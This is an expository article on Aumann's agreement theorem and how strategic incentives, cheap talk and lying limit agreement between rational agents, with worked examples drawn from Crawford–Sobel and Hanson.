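# Aumann agreement between agents with conflicting goals

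## What does Aumann's theorem assume, and where does honesty come in?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in game theory about what rational agents can believe once they know each other's opinions. Suppose two agents start from the same probabilities and then learn different things. If each knows what probability the other now gives to some event, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal, so the agents cannot "agree to disagree". Aumann (1976) published the result in *Agreeing to Disagree* "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right definitions are in place.

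Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied Aumann's theorem for fifty years, partly because it looks false. People who respect each other's intelligence disagree about politics and physics, know that they disagree, and seldom resolve it by talking. So some assumption of the theorem must fail in ordinary life. One possible reason is that people want different things. For example, someone selling a car knows more about it than the buyer does and wants the buyer to think well of it. Whether the two can still end up with equal probabilities depends on how they learn each other's probabilities.

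### States, partitions and posteriors

The model has a finite set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. Both agents start with the same probability distribution over these states, called the common prior. Each agent also has its own information partition, which divides the states into blocks. The agent cannot tell apart states in the same block, and it learns only which block contains the true state. Its posterior for an event is the event's probability given that block, which equals the prior probability of the states in the block where the event happens, divided by the prior probability of the whole block.

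Aumann's own example has four equally likely states, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) numbers 1 to 4. Agent A can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and agent B can tell {1,2,3} from {4}. The event E happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. A knows that the state is 1 or 2, and E happens in only one of these, so A's posterior for E is 1/2. B knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so B's posterior is 1/3.

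The agents disagree, and each knows the other's probability for E. A considers states 1 and 2 possible, and B's probability would be 1/3 in both. B knows that A's probability is 1/2 because it is 1/2 in every state (the block {3,4} also has one state with E and one without).

This does not contradict the theorem, because although both agents know B's number, B does not know that A knows it. B considers state 3 possible, and in state 3 A would know only that the state is 3 or 4. In state 4 B would be certain of E, so for all B knows, A may be unsure whether B's number is 1/3 or 1.

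Common knowledge has no such gap at any level: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann found a way to test for this without checking infinitely many levels, which Liang illustrates with an ant. The two partitions are written as rows, one above the other, and the ant starts on the true state. It may walk anywhere within a block, and it may jump between the rows as long as it stays on the same state. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state the ant can reach. In the example, the ant starts at 1, walks along B's block to 3, jumps to A's row and walks on to 4. It can reach all four states, so only facts that hold in all of them are common knowledge. It is therefore common knowledge that A holds 1/2, but not that B holds 1/3, since that fails in state 4.

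### The theorem and its proof

By Aumann's theorem, if two agents A and B have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂.

For the proof, let P be the set of states that the ant can reach. P consists of whole blocks of A's partition, because an ant that reaches one state of a block can walk to the rest of it. A's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in each of these blocks, which means that p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ · p(Pⱼ) for every block Pⱼ. Summing over the blocks gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P). P also consists of whole blocks of B's partition, so the same argument gives p(E ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P). Both posteriors therefore equal the prior probability of E given P, so they equal each other.

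Loosely, an average of identical numbers is that same number, and A and B average over the same states with the same weights. This argument doesn't apply to the four-state example because B's number varies across the states. It is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, which averages to 1/2, the same as A's number.

The proof uses a set of states, a prior, two partitions and an event. The model includes neither the agents' goals nor any communication between them. The proof holds whether A and B are partners or are trying to ruin each other, as long as their posteriors are common knowledge. Conflicting goals therefore cannot refute the theorem, but they can keep the agents from reaching a situation where it applies.

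### How posteriors become common knowledge

Some facts become common knowledge because they happen in front of two people who see that they are both present. Posteriors are private, so Aumann suggested that the two people "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". Honesty comes in with this mention of trust, which Aumann makes in an informal remark before the formal model.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, turned the remark into a process. In this process, called a dialogue, the agents take turns stating their current posteriors, and each updates on what it hears. They proved that if both partitions are finite, the dialogue reaches a common posterior after finitely many steps. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, write out the updating rule. When the listener hears a number, it keeps only those states in its own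 block in which the speaker would have announced that number.

In the four-state example, with A going first, the agents would make these announcements:

| Announcement | State 1 (true) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B's first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A's second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B's second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

B learns nothing from A's first announcement of 1/2, because A would announce 1/2 in any state. B then announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. A had already ruled out state 4, so A's posterior doesn't change and A announces 1/2 again. If the state were 3, B's announcement would have left A with only state 3, and A would have announced 0. B therefore rules out state 3, which leaves states 1 and 2, and B's posterior moves to 1/2. Neither agent can learn anything more from the other's announcements, and both posteriors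 are now common knowledge.

A gives no reasons and never changes position, but B still comes to agree with A. B does so by working out what A must have seen, not by compromising as people do when they haggle over a price.

The disagreement can last much longer than this. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that for any number of rounds there is an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step, and then agree. Their later paper shows that any finite sequence of announcements can open a rational dialogue for some choice of states and partitions, provided that when one agent announces 0 or 1 the other agrees at once. An outsider who has only the transcript therefore cannot show that the speakers were irrational or that they lied.

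### What the dialogue takes for granted

B ruled out state 3 because A would have announced something other than 1/2 there. The actual state was 1, so A never made that announcement. B's inference therefore requires A to announce its true posterior in every state, including those that did not occur, and B to know this. If A would also have said 1/2 in state 3, for whatever reason, A's second 1/2 would have been as useless to B as the first. This assumption is easy to miss in the updating rule because the notation defines the message as the posterior and so cannot represent a false message.

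Later work states the honesty assumption more openly. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) drops nearly every technical restriction on the dialogue. The states need no probabilities, there may be any number of them, and the conversation may continue past infinitely many rounds. But the agents still "communicate truthfully, do not tell lies and are not driven by strategic motives".

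An example in the same paper suggests that the process doesn't require people to value honesty for its own sake. Three people never speak. Each repeatedly chooses an action for their own benefit, using a cautious rule, and sees some of the others' actions. What each person earns does not depend on what the others do. Crescenzi finds that the actions reveal exactly what truthful messages would have revealed. People with no stake in each other's beliefs can therefore reveal their information just by acting in their own interest. Truthfulness becomes a demanding assumption when they do have a stake in what the others believe.

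### How long honest agents have to talk

Honest agents can reach approximate agreement in a practical amount of time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suspected otherwise, but his paper *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves that they need at most 1/(δε²) announcements for their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to lie within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ under the common prior. For example, agreeing within 1/4 with a probability of 3/4 takes no more than 64 announcements.

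Agents don't have to announce exact numbers. An agent can say whether its estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imaginary onlooker who hears every announcement but has no private information. Each announcement then takes two bits, and the bound has the same form with a larger constant. So for a fixed δ, about 1/ε² bits suffice, no matter how much the agents know.

The proof uses the average, over all states, of the square of the announced number. Each announcement raises this average by exactly the mean squared gap between the new number and the previous one. In the four-state dialogue, the average goes from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8, then stays there because the gap has closed. As long as the agents are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each announcement adds more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps.

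Aaronson concluded that attention should return to where differences in priors come from, since the length of the conversation is not the obstacle. That is fair for honest agents. But Aaronson also lists ways in which real people evade the theorem, and one is that they may not report their opinions candidly or trust others to do so. A common prior resolves some items on that list, such as ambiguous wording, because it includes probabilities for each way of reading an ambiguous sentence. It does not stop A from lying, though it lets B work out how likely A is to lie.

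### Agreement without shared information

An agent's posterior leaves out much of what the agent knows. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears "2/3" cannot tell how much evidence is behind it, and may need several more rounds to find out.

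Sometimes the listener never learns what the speaker saw. Let A and B each toss a fair coin and look only at their own, and let the event be that the two coins differ. Whatever A sees, B's coin differs from it with probability 1/2, so A says 1/2. B says 1/2 for the same reason, and repeating these answers never changes them. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge, as the theorem requires. Yet if they told each other how their coins landed, both would know whether the coins differ. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this "false consensus" in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

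Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that with probability 1 the dialogue takes the agents in one step to the posterior they would have reached by pooling all their information. A LessWrong review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, uses slightly loaded dice to explain why, and the same reasoning works for coins. If B's coin lands heads 51% of the time, A will say 49% after seeing heads and 51% after seeing tails, so B can tell from the number how A's coin landed.

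But this works only if B hears the exact number and knows the prior exactly. Agents who stop talking once they are within a few points of each other are back at 1/2. Agents who round to the nearest ten per cent are too, so the rarity result is little reassurance for people who speak in round numbers.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a more robust guarantee, that agreement pools what the agents know if their private signals are independent of each other given the outcome, like two measurements of the same thing with unrelated errors. The coins fail this condition because, although they are independent at first, each one determines the other once one knows whether they differ.

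A looser version of the condition does not guarantee that agents who agree are accurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example in which both agents see the same coin flip, which largely determines the answer, and each also holds a private bit. The coin and the two bits together would determine the answer completely. The agents agree from the start on 10% or 90%, depending on the coin, and never reach the right answer, which is always 0% or 100%.

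When agents have conflicting goals, equal posteriors are poor evidence that anyone disclosed anything. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored all their evidence and both estimated 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

### The other assumptions

Most criticism of the theorem has focused on the common prior. This assumption comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that differences in probability should trace back entirely to differences in information. Aumann granted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, given how much people disagree, but thought that systematic errors in reasoning could also explain the disagreement. Aaronson defends the assumption with a regress. If a teacher or a career, say, made two people's priors differ, we can go back to the time before it, when their priors were the same, and treat everything since then as information.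 *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives an agreement theorem that requires neither the traditional common prior nor partitions.

Common knowledge is also an extreme requirement, and real agents at best come close to it. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, show that agents whose posteriors are close to common knowledge must still nearly agree. They use two small numbers, δ and ε (unrelated to Aaronson's), to measure how far the posteriors fall short of common knowledge, and prove that the posteriors then differ by at most 2(δ + ε). With both numbers at 0.05, the gap is at most 0.2. Their results also limit the disagreement that noisy communication can cause. But if a speaker picks messages to suit a purpose, the posteriors may be nowhere near common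 knowledge, in which case the bound does not apply.

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, questions premises that Aumann used without listing them. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share and that each updates it by Bayes' rule. It must also be common knowledge that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. If any one of these premises is weakened, agents who share a prior can agree to disagree.

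One of Lederman's examples has six states and two agents, Evens and Odds, who each assign a probability to the state being even. Evens learns which of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} contains the state, and so always assigns 1/2. Odds learns only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. The true state is 1, where both agents have the same prior, which makes all six states equally likely. In states 4 to 6, however, Odds would have had a different prior, with enough extra weight on state 5 to make Odds assign 1/3 there, as in states 1 to 3. So it is common knowledge that Evens assigns 1/2 and Odds assigns 1/3. They share a prior, but it is not common knowledge that they do, and the proof fails because the two agents no longer average with the same weights in every state.

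Honesty raises the same problem. In the four-state dialogue, a truthful A brings B to 1/2 only if B is sure that A would have said 0 in state 3. B must therefore be sure both that A is truthful and that A believed B's report of 1/3, because if A had doubted it, A could not have ruled out state 4. If one agent stands to gain from what the other believes, the other has reason to doubt its reports even when they are true.

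## What happens to the exchange when one side gains by lying?

In the honest four-state dialogue, B raised its probability from 1/3 to 1/2 because A repeated 1/2 when it could have said 0. Now suppose A, like someone selling a car, wants B's probability for the event E to be as high as possible. B still wants only an accurate estimate and reports truthfully. Both know the prior, the partitions and each other's goals.

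The first two announcements are 1/2 and 1/3 as before, and they rule out state 4. If the state is 3, A now knows that E did not happen. An honest second report of 0 would lower B's probability to 0, while a report of 1/2 would raise it to 1/2 if B trusted it. So A says 1/2 in state 3, and also in states 1 and 2, where it is true. B can work this out beforehand. Since A's report is the same in all three states that B considers possible, B ignores it and stays at 1/3.

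| After A's second report | State 1 (true) | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A says | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A's posterior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B's posterior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B's posterior if A were honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A can't get round this by choosing a different number. If one message raised B's probability more than the others did, A would send it in every state, and B would learn nothing from it. *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general rule for cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. If the speaker's preferences don't depend on the state, then in any equilibrium the speaker must be indifferent between all the messages it sends. (In an equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from its strategy, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule given those strategies.) For A, indifference means that every message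 leaves B with the same probability. These probabilities must average to 1/3, so each is 1/3.

The true state is 1, so A is telling the truth and B doesn't believe it. A would have done better here if B could have trusted A, and worse in state 3. Over the three states, B's probability averages 1/3 whether A is honest or not, so the freedom to lie gains A nothing on average, but it makes B less accurate. If we count the truth as 1 when E happens and 0 when it doesn't, B's expected squared error is 1/6 when A is honest and 2/9 when A is free to lie. The difference, 1/18, equals the residual disagreement, which is the expected squared gap between A's posterior and B's after the talk ends.

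The trouble comes from A's stake in what B believes. According to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), agents without such a stake reach agreement even if they act strategically, except where they are indifferent between options.

### Why this does not refute the theorem

A and B share a prior, hold 1/2 and 1/3, and have nothing left to say that would change either number. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because it requires both posteriors to be common knowledge, and only B's is. B holds 1/3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and both agents know that the state is one of these. A holds 1/2 in two of them and 0 in the third, so B can't tell whether A holds 1/2 or 0. It is common knowledge that A said 1/2, which would have been enough in the honest dialogue because there A said 1/2 only when A's posterior was 1/2.

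It is even common knowledge that A and B disagree, because B's posterior is 1/3 and A's is either 1/2 or 0. B doesn't know whether A's posterior is above or below 1/3.

Part of the theorem's proof still works. B's posterior is the prior probability of E given the three remaining states, which equals the average of A's posteriors over those states, (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3. B assigns probability 2/3 to A's posterior being 1/2 and probability 1/3 to its being 0. The expected difference between A's posterior and B's is therefore zero, so B has no reason to move up or down.

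*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves a general version of this. Suppose two agents with a common prior are estimating some quantity. X is the first agent's estimate, and Z is the estimate it expects the second agent to have, so Z − X is the disagreement it expects. Averaged over all the states that common knowledge leaves open, X and Z both equal the average of the quantity itself, so Z − X averages to zero. If it were common knowledge that Z is at least as large as X, then Z − X would be zero or more in every one of those states, and it could average to zero only if it were zero in all of them. So the agents cannot have common knowledge that the first expects the second's estimate to be higher than its own, or that it expects it to be lower.

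In the example, A knows that B will be at 1/3, so Z − X is −1/6 in states 1 and 2 and +1/3 in state 3. The three values add up to zero. A always knows the direction of the gap, which raises the question of why A can't simply announce it.

Suppose A says "you will end up below me". If B could rely on this, B would conclude that the state is 1 or 2 and move to 1/2, which would make the statement false. If A would say the same thing in state 3, B learns nothing from it. By Hanson's second theorem, no agent can *reliably* tell another whether the other's future opinion will be above or below its own present one. This holds at any point in a conversation, even if the agents pick up new private information, so it applies more widely than a theorem about conversations that have ended.

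The word "reliably" contains the honesty assumption. Hanson remarks that the announcement itself has no effect, because the listener can predict its content, and that the speaker's commitment to make it seems to remove the disagreement. A has no way to make that commitment. Hanson's earlier papers on disagreement include a 1991 workshop paper called *Even Adversarial Agents Should Appear to Agree*.

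### Babbling and zero-sum games

Game theorists call the outcome of the four-state example a babbling equilibrium. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines this as an equilibrium in which the sender's strategy doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's strategy doesn't depend on the message.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker gains nothing by choosing them carefully and may as well say the same thing in every state, which makes the listener right to ignore it. This is true whether their goals are identical or opposed, so the existence of a babbling equilibrium is little evidence of conflict. Partners with identical goals also have an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, and one would expect them to find it. Conflicting goals matter because they can eliminate the informative equilibria,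 as in the four-state example, where babbling is the only equilibrium.

Conflict is most severe in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of a zero-sum cheap-talk game gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The listener can always ignore the messages and choose the best action given the prior, so the listener never does worse than under babbling. The speaker can always send the same message whatever the state. The listener's action then doesn't depend on the state, so it can't be better for the listener than the best action given the prior. Because the listener's loss is the speaker's gain, the speaker never does worse than under babbling either. Neither side can do better than babbling unless the other does worse, so both get the babbling payoff.

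This means that messages can carry information only if the listener can't use it. If the listener is trying to estimate a number as accurately as possible, any real information about that number would help the listener and hurt the speaker, so the listener's estimate cannot move at all.

The argument needs payoffs that are exactly opposed. Wolitzky points out that it fails if the two sides merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Talk can also fail completely in games that are far from zero-sum. In the four-state example, honesty would improve B's accuracy without lowering A's average payoff, but no information gets through because A has an incentive to say 1/2 in state 3.

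All of this assumes that each side knows how the other reasons. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) discusses a model by Vincent Crawford in which one player announces a move before a zero-sum game. If both players are fully rational, the listener learns nothing from the announcement. Crawford then adds some speakers who always announce their real intention and some who always announce the opposite, along with some listeners who believe whatever they hear and some who always believe the reverse. With these players added, an announcement is evidence about what kind of speaker is making it, and a calculating speaker can profit by fooling some of the listeners. So talk can matter in a zero-sum game when some players are naive, but it helps one side at the other's expense.

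### Lying without deceiving

A lied in state 3, but B was not taken in. Sobel's paper has definitions that keep these two facts apart.

A message is a lie if the speaker knows that its accepted meaning is false, regardless of the speaker's motives or how the listener reacts.

A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another one that would have left the listener closer to the truth. More exactly, sending message m instead of n is deceptive if the listener's belief after m is a mixture of the belief n would have produced and a belief that gives the true state zero probability. The definition requires a listener whose beliefs respond to the message, but the message need not be a lie or even use words.

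Sobel has a third term, damage, for a message that leads the listener to a worse decision than another message would have.

In state 3, then, A's report of 1/2 is a lie, but it isn't deceptive, because B would have stayed at 1/3 whatever A said. (Sobel hesitates to call any misreported probability a lie. A weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 95% and says 5% seems to be lying, but an outsider may find it hard to establish what the forecaster knew.)

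A lie that everyone expects may do no harm. If everyone who writes letters of recommendation calls good candidates outstanding and average candidates good, experienced readers translate the words back and learn the truth. Sobel mentions the term "puffery" for such claims. The translation works because the labels in cheap talk are arbitrary. If the speaker swaps the messages in any equilibrium and the listener swaps them back, the result is another equilibrium in which the listener knows just as much.

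In the honest dialogue too, if A always added 0.1 to its posterior and B knew it, B would hear 0.6 or 0.1, subtract 0.1, and reach agreement as quickly as before. So agreement requires A to send a different message for each posterior and B to know the code, but the messages don't have to be truthful. If A has a stake in what B believes, it can't keep to any such code, because in state 3 it will always prefer to send whichever message B translates as 1/2.

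A penalty for lying can change that. Sobel describes a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which the speaker's penalty grows as the lie gets further from the truth. Under some conditions, every speaker exaggerates by an amount the listener can work out, so the listener ends up fully informed.

Truthful statements can also be useless. In state 3, A could truthfully say "my probability is either 0 or 1/2", and say the same in states 1 and 2. As long as A can still lie, B learns no more from this than from the false report. So the number of false statements A makes would be a poor measure of how much information B is missing.

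Deception becomes possible when B has some reason to trust A. Suppose B thinks there is a probability h that A reports honestly whatever it stands to gain. On hearing 1/2, B gives states 1 and 2 full weight and state 3 only the weight 1 − h, since an honest A would have said 0 there. B's posterior for E is then 1/(3 − h), which is 0.4 when h = 1/2. A dishonest A in state 3 has deceived B in Sobel's sense, because a report of 0 would have made B certain of state 3. B has still reasoned correctly, since E happens 40% of the time when B hears 1/2 in this situation.

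B's doubt also hurts an honest A, because B's posterior rises only to 0.4 instead of 1/2. If h rises to 0.9, B's posterior after hearing 1/2 is about 0.476, almost the same as an honest A's. But if A is dishonest and the state is 3, A's posterior is 0 while B's is 0.476, a wider gap than if B had not trusted A at all.

### Are ordinary disagreements dishonest?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) rejected the explanation that people disagree because they don't say what they think, but they concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest in another sense.

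Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest if the people involved respect each other's abilities and take each other's stated opinions to be best estimates of the truth. By the agreement theorems, people with a common prior should not knowingly have such disagreements. But people have them constantly, so some assumption must be wrong. Cowen and Hanson doubt that ignorance of the theory is the explanation, because academics who know and accept the theory still disagree, even with each other, so the common prior is the remaining assumption to question.

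Cowen and Hanson think most disagreement arises from people's prior belief, held without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone starts with this belief, they can all dismiss each other's opinions, and small accidents of mood or framing grow into lasting disagreements. Cowen and Hanson leave open whether such priors are irrational, but they argue that people criticise self-favouring beliefs in others while holding them themselves. They call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from people breaking standards they hold others to, and they think self-deception usually hides this from the people who do it.

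They roughly estimate that if one academic in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker free of this bias, and two million academics each had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, about ten pairs of truth-seekers should by now have stopped disagreeing, except for honest disagreements on matters such as values. They knew of no such pair.

The evidence for this is mostly informal, and the argument depends heavily on the common prior. In a 2001 mailing-list post about an early draft, Hanson called the discussion of common priors the weakest part of the argument. The case that people are not simply lying is also weak. Cowen and Hanson say that people have a strong impression of believing what they say, and could hardly be so mistaken about it. That is reasonable for arguments about religion or politics, but less so for a seller or a negotiator, who may know they are bluffing. It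 is also a little inconsistent with the paper's view that people know their own minds badly.

Another piece of Cowen and Hanson's evidence doesn't count against lying. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary says three, Mary can usually predict that John's next figure will be above three. Cowen and Hanson point out that this violates the 2002 theorem, but the theorem is about opinions, and we would expect predictable statements from a speaker who gains by lying. B can predict with certainty, and in public, that A's next *statement* will be 1/2, which is above B's 1/3, although both agents are rational and share a prior.

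Still, lying and self-deception are different, and the four-state example can separate them. Suppose A does not want to mislead B but has a low opinion of B's judgement. In state 3, A at first knows only that the state is 3 or 4. B's report of 1/3 should rule out state 4, but A dismisses it, stays at 1/2, and sincerely reports 1/2. The transcript is identical to the one the lying A produced, and if B knows what A is like, B again ignores the report and stays at 1/3.

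The lying A and the self-deceived A hold different beliefs behind the same transcript. The self-deceived A believes 1/2 in all three states, so both posteriors can be common knowledge and still differ. This is possible because A and B no longer share a prior: A doesn't give B's reports the credit that B gives them. B can say publicly that A's posterior is too high. With the lying A, the prior was shared but A's posterior stayed hidden, so B could not say which way A disagreed. In state 3, the self-deceived A would accept an even-odds bet on E that the lying A would refuse.

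Lying and sincere bias can have the same origin, though. Cowen and Hanson observe that a salesman persuades better if he believes in his product, and they cite the idea that people who find it hard to lie can benefit from changing their beliefs instead. If so, A's stake in B's opinion may first distort what A says and later what A thinks. Removing the stake would end A's reason to lie in the next conversation, but it wouldn't by itself correct a belief A already holds sincerely.

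## How much does a biased speaker still reveal?

In the four-state example, A wanted B's probability to be as high as possible whatever the truth was, and A's reports carried no information. Many speakers want something less extreme. A doctor may want a patient to exercise a little more than the patient would choose to, but not to the point of injury. Both want the amount of exercise to depend on the patient's health, and because of this shared interest, the doctor's advice can carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such a speaker can convey.

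In the simplest version of their model, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker sees ω and sends a cheap-talk message. The listener hears the message and chooses an action a. The listener's loss is (a − ω)², so it sets a to its best estimate of ω. The speaker's loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is the speaker's bias, so it wants the listener to act as if the state were higher than it is by b. Both sides know b.

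Suppose the listener believes every report and the bias b is 0.12. A speaker who sees 0.40 will then say 0.52. If the listener subtracts 0.12 from every report, the speaker does better by adding 0.24. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that announcing the state plus the bias can't be an equilibrium, because it fully reveals the state.

No other code works either, because any two estimates that the speaker can bring about in equilibrium must be at least 2b apart. Take two neighbouring estimates, L and the higher H, and let t be the state in which the speaker is indifferent between them. The speaker's ideal estimate in that state, t + b, is halfway between L and H. L is an average of the states in which the speaker brings it about, and none of these is above t, so L is at most t. L is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and H is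 equally far above it. Only a finite number of estimates this far apart fit between 0 and 1, however many words the speaker has.

### The interval equilibrium

The possible states divide into intervals, and since the speaker can't report the state exactly, it in effect tells the listener only which interval contains ω. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, even when the states aren't equally likely or the losses aren't squared. When the states are equally likely, the listener's best estimate is the midpoint of the reported interval.

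The boundaries have to be in the right places. A speaker whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or speakers just to one side of it would switch. Call the boundary t, the length of the interval below it ℓ, and the length of the one above it ℓ′. The two midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and the speaker wants t + b. It is indifferent if its ideal is equally far from both:

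b + ℓ/2 = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. Messages about high states are vaguer because the speaker is always tempted to claim a higher state. To offset that temptation, the listener's response to the higher message has to be higher than a speaker at the boundary between two intervals wants.

If there are N intervals, their lengths must add up to 1, so the shortest has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. This is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, which limits N. The largest possible N is

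−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Two intervals require 4b < 1, so once b reaches 1/4, only one interval is left, which is babbling. A speaker with a bias of 1/4 still wants the listener's action to rise one for one with the state, but nothing it says about the state is credible.

With b = 0.12, at most two intervals fit. The shorter one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the listener's actions are 0.13 and 0.63. A speaker at 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. At 0.25 the speaker wants 0.37 and prefers the low message, and at 0.27 it wants 0.39 and prefers the high one.

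A speaker at 0.30 also sends the high message, and the listener chooses 0.63, well above the 0.42 the speaker wants. The speaker would be better off if the listener knew the exact state and chose 0.30. But the speaker can't achieve this by saying "0.30", because speakers with lower states would say it too.

### How much disagreement is left

The speaker knows ω and the listener's action is its estimate of ω, so the residual disagreement is the average of (a − ω)². A state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the expected squared distance from the midpoint is then ℓ²/12. The residual disagreement is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. Because the lengths increase in steps of 4b, the sum simplifies to

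1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what would remain if all N intervals had the same length, and the second is the cost of their being unequal. The formula gives these values for the equilibrium with the most intervals:

| Bias b | Intervals | Residual disagreement | Its square root (typical gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.057 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.115 |
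| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.162 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.289 |

Even a rather biased speaker is worth listening to. With a bias of b = 0.12, a single message with two possible values removes more than half of the disagreement that would remain if the speaker said nothing.

But even a small bias leaves a gap between the speaker's and listener's estimates that is typically much larger than the bias itself. At b = 0.01, the speaker wants to move the listener by only 0.01, yet the typical gap is almost six times that. When b is small, the residual disagreement is close to b/3, so the typical gap shrinks only with the square root of the bias. Cutting the bias from 0.04 to 0.01, for example, roughly halves the gap.

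By Aaronson's bound, honest agents, by contrast, can get as close to agreement as they like with enough announcements, and here one exact announcement would be enough. Even an honest speaker restricted to two messages would split the states at 1/2 and leave a residual disagreement of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the biased speaker. Four messages would reduce the honest speaker's figure to 0.005. Extra messages don't help the biased speaker at b = 0.12, because a third interval would not fit between 0 and 1.

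The listener allows for the speaker's bias, so the bias does not raise the listener's estimates on average. When the listener estimates 0.63, the speaker's own estimate is equally likely to be above or below 0.63. This agrees with Hanson's theorem that agents must expect their disagreement to average to zero.

This lack of trust also hurts the speaker. The speaker's average loss is the residual disagreement plus b², or about 0.050 at b = 0.12. If it could commit to telling the truth, its average loss would fall to b², or about 0.014.

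These results depend on some possible states being very close together. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, give an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and the bias b is below 1/4. Full revelation is then an equilibrium. When the state is 0, the speaker wants an action of b, which is closer to 0 than to 1/2, so claiming 1/2 would give the speaker a worse result than telling the truth. A biased speaker can therefore be completely truthful about coarse facts, such as which of three well-separated values is correct, even if the same speaker could not be trusted to report a precise value.

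### Which equilibrium should we expect?

The table shows the best that a single round of cheap talk can achieve. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one, so the theory alone does not determine how much the listener will learn. At b = 0.04, the residual disagreement is 0.083 with one interval, 0.022 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. Most of the reduction comes from moving from one interval, which is babbling, to two.

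People often call the equilibrium with the most intervals the most informative. Chen and colleagues warn that this name is a little misleading, because adding an interval moves the other boundaries too. At b = 0.04, the boundaries are at about 0.173 and 0.507 with three intervals, and at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 with four. A listener with four intervals is better informed on average, but can't distinguish some pairs of states that a listener with three could.

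One argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium is that both sides prefer it before the speaker learns the state, because more intervals lower the expected loss for both. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) lists this among the model's general properties under a regularity condition, which the uniform case satisfies. Chen and colleagues do not find the argument compelling, because the speaker already knows the state when it talks. With b = 0.12, for example, a speaker at 0.38 wants an action of exactly 0.5, which is what babbling gives it.

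The usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria in signalling games don't help, because they depend on how a listener would interpret a message that nobody was expected to send. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use, which leaves no unexpected message to interpret. A stricter test by the economist Joseph Farrell assumes that unused messages always exist and that listeners sometimes have to take them literally. In the uniform case, it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

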